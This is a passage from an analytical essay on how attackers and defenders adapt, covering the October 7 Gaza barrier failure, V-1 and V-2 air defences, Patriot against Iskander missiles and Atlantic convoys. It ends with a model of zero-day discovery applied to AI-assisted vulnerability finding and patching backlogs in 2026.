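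The dispute affects how well the example supports the invasion model. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that if both sides had had twice the resources, the defence would plausibly have done notably better, because France could have covered more of its border. They are probably right that a full wall is far more than twice as useful as half a wall, but extra troops close a gap only if the defender sends some of them there. The model's defender spreads its forces to minimise the breakthrough, whereas Gamelin concentrated his in Belgium and behind the forts. If he had divided twice as many troops in the same way, Sedan would have had twice as many defenders and perhaps twice as many attackers.

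### The Gaza barrier

In 2021 Israel completed a barrier along its border with Gaza. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* puts the cost at $1.1 billion and describes defences above and below ground, including radar, cameras, sensors and remote-controlled weapons. Israel had started the project after its 2014 war with Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, revealed an extensive network of tunnels into Israeli territory.

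Most of the money therefore went underground. Only 122 million of an estimated 5 billion shekels, or about 2.4%, paid for the fence above ground, according to an investigation by the Israeli news outlet N12 reported in the Jerusalem Post. The underground part seems to have worked. The Defence Ministry says the barrier disrupted more than 30 tunnels and prevented new ones. But Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that the border defences also forced Hamas to develop ways of invading without tunnels. Because Israel had closed the routes Hamas used in the previous war, Hamas prepared to attack over the ground.

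The attack began at 6:29 a.m. on 7 October 2023. Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*, which draws on the inquiries of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), reports that 671 soldiers and fourteen crewed tanks were in the area. Some other reports put the number of soldiers at 767. The barrier is 59 kilometres long, according to Middle East Eye, so even if all 671 soldiers had been on watch and evenly spaced, there would have been one for every 88 metres.

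In the first half hour, 1,175 attackers crossed the border under cover of 1,400 rockets and mortar shells. They outnumbered the soldiers by less than two to one, well short of the three to one that attackers are traditionally said to need. But they chose where to fight, attacking army outposts, the headquarters of the Gaza Division, an intelligence base and the main road junctions. About 5,500 attackers eventually entered through 114 openings and along 59 routes, and the attack also involved drones, paragliders and boats. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage.

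These counts have changed over time. The Jewish Chronicle reported an earlier Gaza Division estimate of 6,000 infiltrators and 119 breaches, which replaced a figure of 60 breaches. About 3,800 of the 6,000 belonged to Hamas's elite force, and the rest included looters. The difference between 114 and 119 breaches matters little, but comparisons between the number of attackers and the size of the garrison need to account for the fact that not all the attackers were trained fighters.

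They also arrived at different times. About 600 more came between seven and nine o'clock, so roughly two-thirds of the 5,500 must have entered after nine, through gaps that were still open. By 7:58 the army had decided to seal the border with air strikes, but the order to hit anyone moving within a kilometre of the fence came only at 9:40. General Yaron Finkelman, who led the army's Southern Command, told investigators that discussing the border closure earlier could have brought a strike an hour and a half sooner. A model with one round leaves out the possibility that a few hundred attackers open a gap and thousands follow them through it.

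### Barrier, garrison and warning

The barrier, the soldiers behind it and the intelligence services all failed on the morning of October 7, and it is easy to blame one for another's failures. The Media Line's *IDF Review Outlines Chain of Failures on October 7* reports that a later review by the army's chief of staff separately listed weaknesses in defensive infrastructure, intelligence collection, early warning and operational concepts.

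The Israeli army now says it designed the barrier to control mass protests and small infiltrations, not to stop a large surprise attack, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). A senior officer told N12 that the fence was supposed to delay attackers by only fifteen minutes and could not withstand explosives or even a tractor. The Defence Ministry likewise says it built the fence to stop infiltration, not a mass breach with explosives. These statements came after the attack and make the barrier's performance look better. Before the attack, the head of the project, Eran Ophir, had said that the upper fence would respond to all the threats in the area.

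Hamas had also found out what the fence could withstand. N12 reported that in the weeks before the attack, Hamas tested motorcycles, small bridges and explosives there, and that a week beforehand it blew up a beam critical to the structure. The army did not respond. A former adviser on tunnel warfare, named only as Langotsky, said he had proposed an exercise in which someone would play Hamas and look for ways through, but he did not think anyone had run it.

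The barrier's electronics failed differently, because their failures were correlated. Cameras and remote-controlled guns let a few soldiers watch and defend a long border, but only while the equipment works. Ynet's *IDF probe*, on the inquiry into the fall of the Paga outpost, says that Hamas struck the sector's intelligence-gathering systems when the attack began, and disabled other equipment that could have given the defenders a significant advantage. News reports soon after the attack described small drones dropping explosives on communications towers and remote-controlled guns. The same strikes could stop commanders from seeing the attack, disable the guns and leave the remaining soldiers without help. By half past eight, the army's headquarters was receiving reports of only 55% of the active incidents.

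Even a fence that holds for fifteen minutes is useful if enough soldiers can reach the breach in that time, but here too few soldiers were close enough. Zitun reports from the inquiries that confidence in the barrier had led the army to reduce the number of troops on the border. One of the Gaza Division's emergency reserve battalions was away training in the Golan Heights, at the other end of the country. N12 found that some of the fourteen tanks did not work properly because of budget restrictions, and that the army had rejected proposals for better guns because of their cost.

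The soldiers at Paga were also poorly prepared. They had trained mainly for disturbances at the fence, not for a large raid, and they were severely short of weapons and equipment during the fighting. Nine attackers entered the outpost through its vehicle gate at 6:55. Across the Paga area, the attackers killed eighteen soldiers and commanders.

Mobile troops made a large difference where they did arrive early. At half past seven, units from the division that guards the Egyptian border arrived from the south, and their tank crews stopped two battalions of Hamas's elite force from seizing communities around Kerem Shalom. This is a single case, but it suggests that more soldiers within quick reach could have saved many people even without a stronger fence.

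Intelligence failed long before the morning of the attack. Southern Command's worst case was about seventy attackers coming from two places. When the Gaza Division raised its highest infiltration alert at 6:38, it also assumed about seventy, at four to eight places. Nearly eighty times as many attacked. Yet military intelligence had reportedly obtained a detailed Hamas invasion plan in 2018, which it later called "Jericho Wall" and which described thousands of fighters crossing the border above ground. Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations based on the plan in July 2022, but none were made. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff in 2023, first heard of the plan two weeks after the war began.

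Senior officers discounted such evidence because they assumed Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war", in the words of an army summary quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). The fighting in 2021 had strengthened this belief. According to DW, the army concluded at the time that it had dealt Hamas a severe blow and that the underground barrier had reduced infiltration to a minimum. On the night before the attack, Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards and made unusual preparations, but intelligence officers did not raise the alarm.

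The inquiries don't entirely agree about how much evidence of the attack there was beforehand. One found that nobody in intelligence, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of it. Lappin reports that an expert panel under General Sami Turgeman later concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of information, "quite the opposite". Both findings could be partly true if analysts had the information but did not read it as a warning. The panel's conclusion, though, fits the history of the Jericho Wall plan much better.

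The panel also graded the army's earlier inquiries. According to Ynet, it judged nine thorough and reliable, including the one on the defensive concept along the Gaza border, and five unfit to learn from, including the one on the night before the attack. The findings about how Israel planned to defend the border therefore deserve more trust than those about the last few hours before the attack. But the army was investigating itself in all of these inquiries, and the police and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, did not cooperate with the one into its operations directorate. Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

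On this evidence, the lack of warning probably weakened the defence most. Israel had far more troops than Hamas and could move many of them to the border within hours, so a day's notice would have let it fill the gaps. A stronger fence would have delayed the attackers longer, but the army did not know in the first hours how large the attack was. More soldiers on the border would have helped even without warning, because they would have been close to the breaches.

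But the barrier, the garrison and the intelligence service all depended on the same estimate, that a few dozen attackers would come. The army relied on intelligence to tell it when the border needed more troops and on the barrier to hold until they came, and it judged both adequate for an attack of that size. When the estimate proved wrong, all three defences were too weak at once.

Sabag, an officer and former chief engineer of the army, investigated the barrier's failure and compared it with the Maginot Line and the Bar-Lev Line, the Israeli fortifications on the Suez Canal that Egypt broke through in 1973. He said that long, expensive projects like these create excessive confidence. He is right about the confidence, but France expected its forts to divert the attack and had prepared a large army to meet it, although it sent that army to the wrong place. Israel, by contrast, closed the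 tunnels and then kept fewer than a thousand soldiers on the ground above them.

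## Measures and countermeasures: which side adapts faster

After Israel's underground barrier closed the tunnels from Gaza, Hamas prepared to cross above ground. Successful defences often provoke countermeasures like this, which are changes in equipment or tactics made to defeat a particular defence or attack. A defence that dominated last year's attacks may do badly once attackers find a good countermeasure. How much less effective it becomes, and for how long, depends partly on how fast each side can adapt.

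### The adaptation cycle

Defenders tune a defence to the attacks they have seen. Some attacks then fail, and the attackers try to work out why. They change one feature of their attacks, such as height or route, and do better until the defenders notice the change, understand it and respond. The attackers then look for something else to change.

Let x be the leakage (the share of attacks that get through) while the defence is well tuned, and y the leakage after the attackers have changed something. If the attackers take a time tₐ to find each change and the defenders take a time t_d to respond, then over many cycles

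average leakage = (tₐ × x + t_d × y) / (tₐ + t_d)

Suppose 10% of attacks succeed against a new defence, and 80% succeed once attackers have adapted to it. If each side takes six months to respond to the other, the average success rate is 45%. If the defenders cut their response time to one month, it falls to 20%. If the attackers then cut theirs to one month as well, it returns to 45%, because only the ratio of the two response times matters. The defenders can also reach 20% without responding faster, by building a defence that still stops 70% of attacks after the attackers have adapted to it.

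The formula assumes a steady rate of attack, which overstates how well the defence does, since attackers will send more while their advantage lasts. It also doesn't explain what determines the two times. Changing settings takes less time than introducing new hardware, which may need factories and trained crews. A change can also reduce performance, for example by shortening range. Each side must also understand a problem before it can respond. A defender with wreckage and radar records may know how an attack succeeded, while the attacker may know only that a missile never arrived.

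### The V-1 flying bomb

Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London on 13 June 1944. Each was a small pilotless jet aircraft carrying nearly a ton of explosive. Britain met them with fighters over the Channel and the south coast, then a belt of anti-aircraft guns on the hills south of London, then balloons trailing steel cables.

The guns struggled to hit the flying bombs, even though the bombs couldn't dodge. The British had expected them to fly at 6,000 or 7,000 feet, but they came in at 2,000 to 3,000. Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded the air defences, explains in The London Gazette (1948) that this was too high for the light guns and that the bombs crossed the sky too fast for heavy-gun crews to aim by hand. Gunners also had to hold their fire whenever a fighter chased a bomb into the gun belt, and sometimes they noticed the fighter too late. During the first five weeks,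 about half the bombs that crossed the coast reached London.

On 13 July Hill decided to move the guns from the hills to the coast. The table gives the share of observed bombs that the defences destroyed before and after the move, according to *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history.

| Period in 1944 | Share of observed bombs destroyed |
|---|---|
| First five weeks, on average | just under 43% |
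| Week before 6 July | 41% |
| 6 to 13 July | 57% |
| First week after the move (from 17 July) | 50% |
| Third week of August | 74% |
| Fourth week of August | 62% |
| Last few days of the main campaign | 83% |

Good weather and a lighter attack had helped the fighters in the second week of July. The rate then fell, as Hill had expected, because the new gun belt cut the fighters' patrol area in two and the guns did not make up the loss at once. His superior had suggested trying the belt on a short stretch of coast first, but a week's trial might well have looked like a failure.

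*The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to the same history, reports that the guns destroyed 9% of observed bombs before the move and 32% between then and early September. The fighters' share fell from 32% to 22%, and the balloons' rose from 2% to 5%.

The guns improved for several reasons at once. New American radar sets, the SCR-584, tracked each bomb, and new predictors calculated where to aim. The proximity fuze made a shell burst automatically when it came close enough to the target. The British had doubted whether the fuze was safe to use over land, because a shell that missed might fall and explode among civilians. Moving the guns to the coast reduced this danger, because the shells and most of the bombs they hit fell into the sea. The radar also worked better there, away from echoes off the hills. *The Flying Bomb* attributes most of the improvement to the move, but nobody can separate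 its effect from that of the fuze, because the gunners could hardly have used the fuze inland.

The heavy guns were ready in their new positions less than four days after Hill decided to move them. The move took 23,000 people and 3,000 miles of cable, and Hill ordered it without asking the Air Staff, who reprimanded him. But this quick response depended on slower work by others. Hill had been waiting for the new radar since February, and its crews needed weeks of training after it arrived at the end of June.

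Germany did little to change the bomb itself. It flew more slowly than its designers had planned, and one of them said later that they could have fixed the fault without much difficulty. By his account, the German high command believed that a slow bomb would draw more guns and fighters away from the battle in Normandy. Hitler also seems to have thought it was fast enough. Hill reports that a demonstration with a captured Spitfire convinced Hitler that British fighters could not catch it. This was true of the older model used, but not of the newest Spitfires. The British, meanwhile, could watch about a hundred engagements a day and count the results by weapon.

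The Germans adapted much better on the ground. Allied bombers had wrecked many of the first launching sites in France before the campaign began, so the Germans built simpler ones that were hard to hit and too numerous to destroy. They also moved their stores underground, while the Allies kept bombing depots the Germans no longer used. By September the Allies had aimed nearly 98,000 tons of bombs at flying-bomb targets, about forty times the weight of explosive that had reached London, and the launching rate had fallen only briefly.

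Skylighters, a military history site, quotes a wartime British estimate of the campaign's cost to each side. For every pound Germany spent, the Allies lost £1.46 in damage and production and spent £1.88 on bombing, £0.30 on fighters and £0.16 on static defences such as guns. If these figures are right, the Allies spent nearly twelve times as much on bombing as on static defences, even though the static defences did far more to stop the German bombs.

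### Around the flank, and the V-2

Allied armies overran the launching sites at the start of September, so the guns were effective against the main attack for only a few weeks. Germany then launched flying bombs from aircraft over the North Sea so that they could approach from new directions. Britain extended its line of guns up the east coast, but on 24 December about fifty aircraft went around the northern end and launched their bombs at Manchester. Thirty bombs crossed the coast, and the defences destroyed none of them. Only one reached Manchester, but the attack killed 37 people.

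Hill ordered sixty heavy guns to the area within hours, and the Germans did not try it again. The units that launched bombs from aircraft lost 77 planes from all causes, and only 66 of the about 1,200 bombs they launched between September and January reached London. In March 1945 the Germans fired 275 of a new, longer-range model from the Netherlands, and thirteen reached London. Its lighter construction gave it no advantage against the guns, which destroyed 70% of those that came within sight of the defences. These countermeasures had changed where the bombs came from, but the guns were still firing at targets that flew low and straight.

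The V-2 rocket, which began falling on London on 8 September 1944, came down at several times the speed of sound, so fighters couldn't catch it and gunners had no time to aim. Its crews fired it from mobile launchers, which were even harder to bomb than the V-1's ramps. The defensive improvements made that summer were all useless against it, and the attacks stopped only in late March 1945, when Allied armies threatened to cut off the launch crews.

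Germany had been developing both the flying bomb and the rocket for years, so it did not invent the rocket to get past Hill's guns. *The Long-Range Rocket* recounts that at the end of 1943 the rocket still had a fault that made it burst too early. An attacker developing two weapons at once can have the second almost ready when the defender learns to stop the first. But the rocket was very expensive. Although the defences never stopped one, rockets delivered about 520 tonnes of explosive to London, compared with about 2,400 from flying bombs.

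### Iskander missiles against Patriot

In autumn 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate against Russian ballistic missiles had fallen from 37% in August to 6%, although Russia was firing fewer of them. Forces News' *Patriot-proof* dates the lower figure to September, and the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann, in Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?*, to October.

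The underlying data show a less dramatic fall. *Iskander*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives counts for Russia's Iskander-M and the similar North Korean KN-23, which Russia also fires.

| Period in 2025 | Missiles launched | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year to the summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

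In these counts, 37% is the rate for four months, and October's rate is three times the reported 6%. The summer also looks like the exception, because Ukraine's rate in October was close to its rate in the spring. A comparison that starts in August therefore starts near a peak.

Monthly rates are also unreliable because they can depend on whether the month includes one or two good nights. Ukraine usually stops either most of the missiles in an attack or none. It intercepted nothing in 36 of the summer's 50 attacks, while six attacks accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions. In one of those six, it stopped 17 of 27 missiles, and leaving out that attack lowers the summer rate to 33%.

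Russia probably changed its ballistic missiles. TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency attributed Patriot's trouble intercepting them to improvements that let them change course in flight. Patriot predicts where a missile will be and sends an interceptor to meet it, so a late turn can make the interceptor miss.

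RUSI considers a steeper flight path the first plausible explanation. A missile that climbs higher comes down faster, which gives the defenders less time. It can also turn harder, because the force available for turning depends on the pressure of the air flowing past,

pressure = ½ × air density × speed²

so doubling the speed at a given height quadruples the force. The missile pays for this in range, and RUSI notes that Russia had been hitting more targets close to the territory it controls. But the newer Patriot interceptors have hit test targets much faster than an Iskander, so a steeper path should not defeat them easily. Hoffmann also finds the explanation plausible, for a partly different reason. He thinks a steep path leaves less room for sideways manoeuvres, and that Russia may have accepted this to shorten the defenders' reaction time. Whichever is right, he says, Russia could make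 the change in software without altering any hardware.

Better decoys would also fit the reports of a software upgrade. The Iskander can carry six decoys to mislead the interceptor's radar, but RUSI found no concrete evidence that they had improved. RUSI rejects a third explanation, that larger salvos overwhelmed the defence, because Ukraine often does better when Russia fires more missiles at once.

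Hoffmann suggests two explanations that require no change to the missile. Russia may have fired more often at places that Patriot does not cover, especially near the front. Ukrainian crews may also have fired one interceptor at each missile instead of two or three, saving their supply but letting more missiles through. Hoffmann concedes that the second explanation would not account for a sudden fall in the autumn, because interceptors were already scarce in August. To settle the question, Ukraine would have to publish how many missiles its crews tried to intercept.

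The timing also counts against a single Russian upgrade as the explanation. A Ukrainian air force spokesman described the manoeuvres and new decoys in May, and the American assessment covered April to June, but Ukraine had its best months of the year after that. Russia may have made a further change in the autumn, but it is at least as likely that Ukraine had a few unusually good nights in the summer and that several of Hoffmann's factors then worked against it together.

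In November, Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington said that Patriot's manufacturers were working with Ukraine to update the system against the changed missiles (Roaten, *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences*). The interception rate recovered in January 2026 but had fallen back to 30% by February, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's figures. It was 40% in June, according to Euromaidan Press' *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine* (2026).

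The software updates and new deliveries of interceptors may have helped, but results still varied enormously from night to night. That January, Ukraine stopped only two of 18 ballistic missiles in one overnight attack, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Chart of the week* (2026). By July the shortage of interceptors mattered more than any change in flight path, and *Why do Russian strikes on Kyiv become harder to intercept?* (Polishchuk, 2026) describes Russia as exploiting the shortage.

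An erratic defence may still be useful in a different war. In Ukraine, Russia can attack a target again if the first missiles fail. RUSI argues that in a war with NATO, Russia would have to be sure of disabling certain targets early, and it could not plan on an average interception rate when the defence is likely to stop either all of the missiles or none of them.

### Convoys in the Atlantic

German submarines tried to cut Britain's supply lines for most of the Second World War. The Allies protected merchant ships by sailing them in convoys with warships around the edge. Lancaster University's *Influential People* credits the physicist Patrick Blackett, who led operational research (the scientific study of military operations) at the Admiralty, with showing that larger convoys protected more ships. Many people had expected a large convoy to be a large target. According to a Naval Submarine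 League book review, the British first noticed in the records that the number of ships sunk did not depend on convoy size, and worked out a theory later, if at all.

*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, an American naval analysis, found the same pattern in 114 convoys that crossed the western Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column below is the average loss divided by the midpoint of each size range.

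| Ships in convoy | Average number of escorts | Average ships sunk per convoy | Approximate chance of losing any one ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| 30 to 49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50 to 69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

If each convoy loses one ship, 900 ships crossing in convoys of 30 lose 30 ships, while the same number crossing in convoys of 90 lose ten. The larger convoys in the table had almost the same number of escorts as the small ones, so extra protection doesn't explain their lower loss rate.

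Losses per attack rise with size while a convoy is small, then level off, mainly because a submarine can attack only the ships within reach. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards passes through three or four columns of ships at most. American submarines sank 0.23 ships on average when they met a Japanese ship alone and 1.07 when they met a convoy of ten, but each ship in the convoy was still less than half as likely to sink as a ship alone.

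Convoys are also harder to find. A submarine can see a large convoy from farther away, mostly because some ship in it is usually making smoke, but the sighting range grows much more slowly than the number of ships. If it grows with the cube root of the number, n, sailing in convoys of n multiplies the number of sightings by

n^(1/3) / n = n^(−2/3)

Submarines would sight convoys of thirty ships about a tenth as often as they would sight the same ships sailing alone. According to the analysis's estimates, escorts then halved a submarine's chance of getting into a firing position, but a submarine that did so sank twice as many ships. These effects cancel, so total losses should also be about a tenth of those for ships sailing alone.

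Larger convoys also use escorts better. A convoy with three times as many ships at the same spacing covers three times the area, but its edge is only about 1.7 times as long. With three times as many escorts, each guards a little over half as much edge. Pooling the available aircraft helps in the same way. In the analysis's worked example, with a fixed supply of ships, escorts and flying hours, a ship's risk in a convoy of 90 was about a tenth of its risk in a convoy of 30.

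### Wolf packs, aircraft and intelligence

Germany countered the convoy with the wolf pack. The first submarine to sight a convoy followed it and reported its position by radio, and headquarters sent others to join the attack. By the American estimate, a pack of ten would cancel the whole benefit of a convoy of thirty if all ten attacked, but in practice many never did. Off the American coast in early 1942, ships in convoy were sinking at 4% a month and ships sailing alone at 20%. Convoys had thus cut losses to a fifth, rather than the tenth expected against a single submarine, which would be consistent with about two submarines in each attack.

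The Allies reduced the remaining losses with more escorts and with aircraft. In pack attacks during 1941 and 1942, each submarine sank 0.88 ships on average when a convoy had one to four escorts, but 0.34 when it had ten to fifteen. Aircraft helped mainly by forcing submarines to dive. Submarines could overtake a convoy on the surface but not underwater, so a submarine that had to stay down lost contact, and the pack could not gather. In late 1942, convoys with submarines nearby lost 0.60 ships a day to torpedoes with air cover and 1.75 without it. This comparison is fairly convincing because it involves the same convoys and packs of similar size.

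The largest gap in Allied air cover was in mid-ocean, beyond the range of most aircraft. Intelligence helped the Allies keep ships away from the submarines there, and a few dozen convoys were easier to steer around a known pack of submarines than hundreds of single ships would have been. The Allies could also locate submarines from their radio reports and sometimes decipher the reports, although for part of the war Germany was also reading Allied messages about convoys. In the spring of 1943, long-range aircraft and small aircraft carriers closed the gap. Germany lost about forty submarines in May, and Admiral Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main convoy routes.

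This protection slowed shipping. Ships waited in port for convoys to form, then sailed at the speed of the slowest. According to the American analysis, coastal ships in convoy carried only 69% of the cargo they could have carried alone. At the loss rates of early 1942, convoys would have delivered more in total than ships sailing alone only if the war lasted longer than about seven months.

### Why the convoys held

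The convoys held even though the Allies were slow to adapt. Germany was using wolf packs by the autumn of 1940, and the Allies took more than two years to defeat them. By comparison, Britain answered the flying bomb in about two months and the attack on Manchester within days. In the earlier formula, t_d was long for the convoys but y stayed fairly low, because a ship in convoy was much safer than a ship alone even after Germany had adapted.

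It stayed low because the convoy's advantage depended mainly on two limits that Germany could not change quickly: the range of a torpedo and the slow speed of a submerged submarine. Germany could change where its submarines gathered and how they communicated, but each still had to find a convoy and could reach only part of it. The guns on the English coast had a similar advantage as long as the flying bomb flew straight and low, though they protected only the places behind them. Patriot depends much more on predicting a missile's flight path, which Russia can apparently alter by reprogramming its missiles.

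Slow adaptation hurts some defenders more than others. If the enemy can reprogram its attack, the defence needs updates almost as quickly, or enough interceptors to keep working until they arrive. A defence that depends on the enemy's hardware has more time, but hardware can still change, as it did with the V-2, and attackers can go where there is no defence. In 1940, a single German submarine sank 43,000 tons of shipping in 26 days, and its crew reported unescorted ships and weakly protected convoys, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. In early 1942, German submarines found easy targets off the American coast, where many ships still sailed alone.

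Germany eventually built a submarine fast enough underwater to pursue most convoys without surfacing. It would have weakened the protection that aircraft gave, but only two began combat patrols before Germany surrendered.

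## Finding and fixing software flaws as AI scales both sides

In computer security, attackers and defenders usually study the same software, and either can find a flaw first. If the developers find it, they can write a patch, which protects everyone who installs it. A flaw that only an attacker knows about is called a zero-day. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, for example, used four zero-days in Windows. AI helps both sides search for flaws, so attackers could end up with more zero-days or fewer.

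### The zero-day model

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the problem as a search through a fixed stock of N flaws. A and D now stand for the effort the attacker and the defender put into searching, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The defender includes everyone who wants the software fixed. Both sides find flaws at random, what one finds has no bearing on what the other finds, and nobody adds new flaws during the search. A flaw the attacker finds is therefore a zero-day with a probability equal to the share of flaws the defender has missed, so

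E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

where S is the number of zero-days the attacker gets. The minimums are there because nobody can find more than N flaws.

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side makes an effort of 1, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days. This rises to 2.5 at efforts of 5, then falls to 1.6 at 8 and zero at 10. The ten-point front shows the same offensive-then-defensive scaling. Two small searches rarely find the same flaw, so extra effort on both sides mostly gives the attacker flaws that the defender has missed. As the searches grow, they overlap more, and the expected number of zero-days starts to fall once each side has found half the flaws.

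If the attacker needs only one zero-day, the average makes the later phase look safer than it is. Suppose each side finds exactly eight of the ten flaws. The attacker has no zero-day only if the two lists are identical, which happens one time in 45, so it has at least one about 98% of the time. When each side finds nine, the chance is still 90%, so the risk falls little until the defender's search is almost complete.

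Large programs may have far more than ten flaws. With a thousand flaws and ten found by each side, the attacker expects 9.9 zero-days, and doubling the defender's effort only lowers this to 9.8. Eric Rescorla similarly argued that searching does defenders little good, because attackers will rarely have found the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the most sophisticated study of rediscovery supports his view but doesn't settle the matter. In their model, his conclusion holds when both sides have found few of the flaws, but not once both have tools that can find most of them.

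### Overlap, new code and slow repairs

Two sides that use similar AI tools will probably find many of the same flaws. Suppose any good tool finds three of the ten flaws, and each side finds two more at random among the other seven. Each side still finds five, but the attacker now expects about 1.4 zero-days, instead of the 2.5 expected when all five are found at random. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that highly optimised tools may overlap more than people searching in their own ways, which would favour the defender. But an attacker who runs the same tool a month before the defender has that month to exploit everything it finds.

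Programmers also keep adding flaws. Suppose they add 20 a month, each side finds 10% of the flaws it doesn't yet know each month, and the defender immediately fixes the ones it finds. The attacker finds half of the flaws first, so it gains ten zero-days a month. It keeps each for an average of ten months before the defender finds it too, and so holds about 100 at a time. If both sides search twice as fast, the attacker still gains ten a month but keeps each for only five months, and holds about 50. That hurts a government that stockpiles zero-days for a future war, but makes little difference to a criminal who uses each one within a week.

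If AI also doubles the number of flaws that programmers add, the attacker gains 20 a month and holds 100 again. In a 2025 analysis, Lohn expects AI to leave defenders with more products to protect and to make those products more complex, though it may also help them design software with fewer flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that AI would decisively favour defence if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their software and find them faster than new ones appear.

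Their model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. But someone still has to write a patch, and users have to install it. The table below uses the earlier case of ten flaws and equal searches. In the third column, the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds. The last column gives the number of flaws an attacker can use against someone who has installed no patches, assuming the attacker learns of each flaw when its patch comes out.

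| Flaws each side finds | Usable if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable if it fixes half | Usable against someone who installs no patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

If defenders fix half or less of what they find, growth on both sides helps the attacker at every scale. Someone who never installs patches is even worse off, because attackers learn from the defenders' searches about flaws they had missed. Better AI on both sides can therefore protect one organisation and expose another that runs the same program.

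### What AI found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic says in its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before.

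Earlier searches of the Firefox browser seem to have missed many flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many as it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, a newer model. New code is unlikely to explain so many, so the 22 were probably a small part of the flaws that already existed.

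Duplicate reports support the same conclusion. In the zero-day model, the share of one searcher's finds that other people already know estimates the share of all flaws those people have found. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of a new Anthropic scanner. They judged 96 genuine, and 11 of those were duplicates. That suggests defenders had already found about 11% of such flaws. The true share may be lower, because some of the 11 duplicated other findings from the scanner and different searchers tend to find the same easy flaws. By this rough measure, defenders were far below the halfway point at which growth starts to favour them.

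Models have also become better at carrying out whole attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on "cyber ranges" that simulate attacks with many steps. According to Anthropic, the institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its ranges from start to finish. Such a model would help an attacker carry out attacks as well as find flaws, although success in a simulation doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against an organisation that notices it and responds.

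Most of these results come from Anthropic, which sells the models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and complains that the company asks for trust instead of releasing details. Mozilla's fixes are harder to dismiss because they went into a browser whose code anyone can inspect.

### From finding to fixing

Anthropic also searches for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. It publishes running totals of the flaws it has found and reported. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the reports and patches for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures. The last two rows are derived from the others.

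| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that led to a patch doubled, but the number still waiting tripled. Maintainers received about 650 reports a month over this period and patched about 100. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the reports already waiting in November. The real backlog is smaller, because 3,225 of the reports were sent without an independent check, and some will be wrong or unimportant. Many reports are also recent. The 12% patched is still far below half, so on these figures, faster discovery in open-source software mostly adds to the number of known, unfixed flaws.

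Some critics make the record look worse than it is. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 added since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never answered the report. The higher count already stood at 421 in September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. So maintainers released about 200 more fixes in the two months when VulnCheck counted 15. Fixing is slow, but it has not stalled. (VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject too.)

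Checking reports takes much of the time. Anthropic says that human review limits how many flaws it can report, and that it has confirmed some flaws it hasn't yet had the capacity to pass on. Outside firms had checked only 6,376 of its 37,966 findings, and judged 94.2% of those valid. They count a flaw as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

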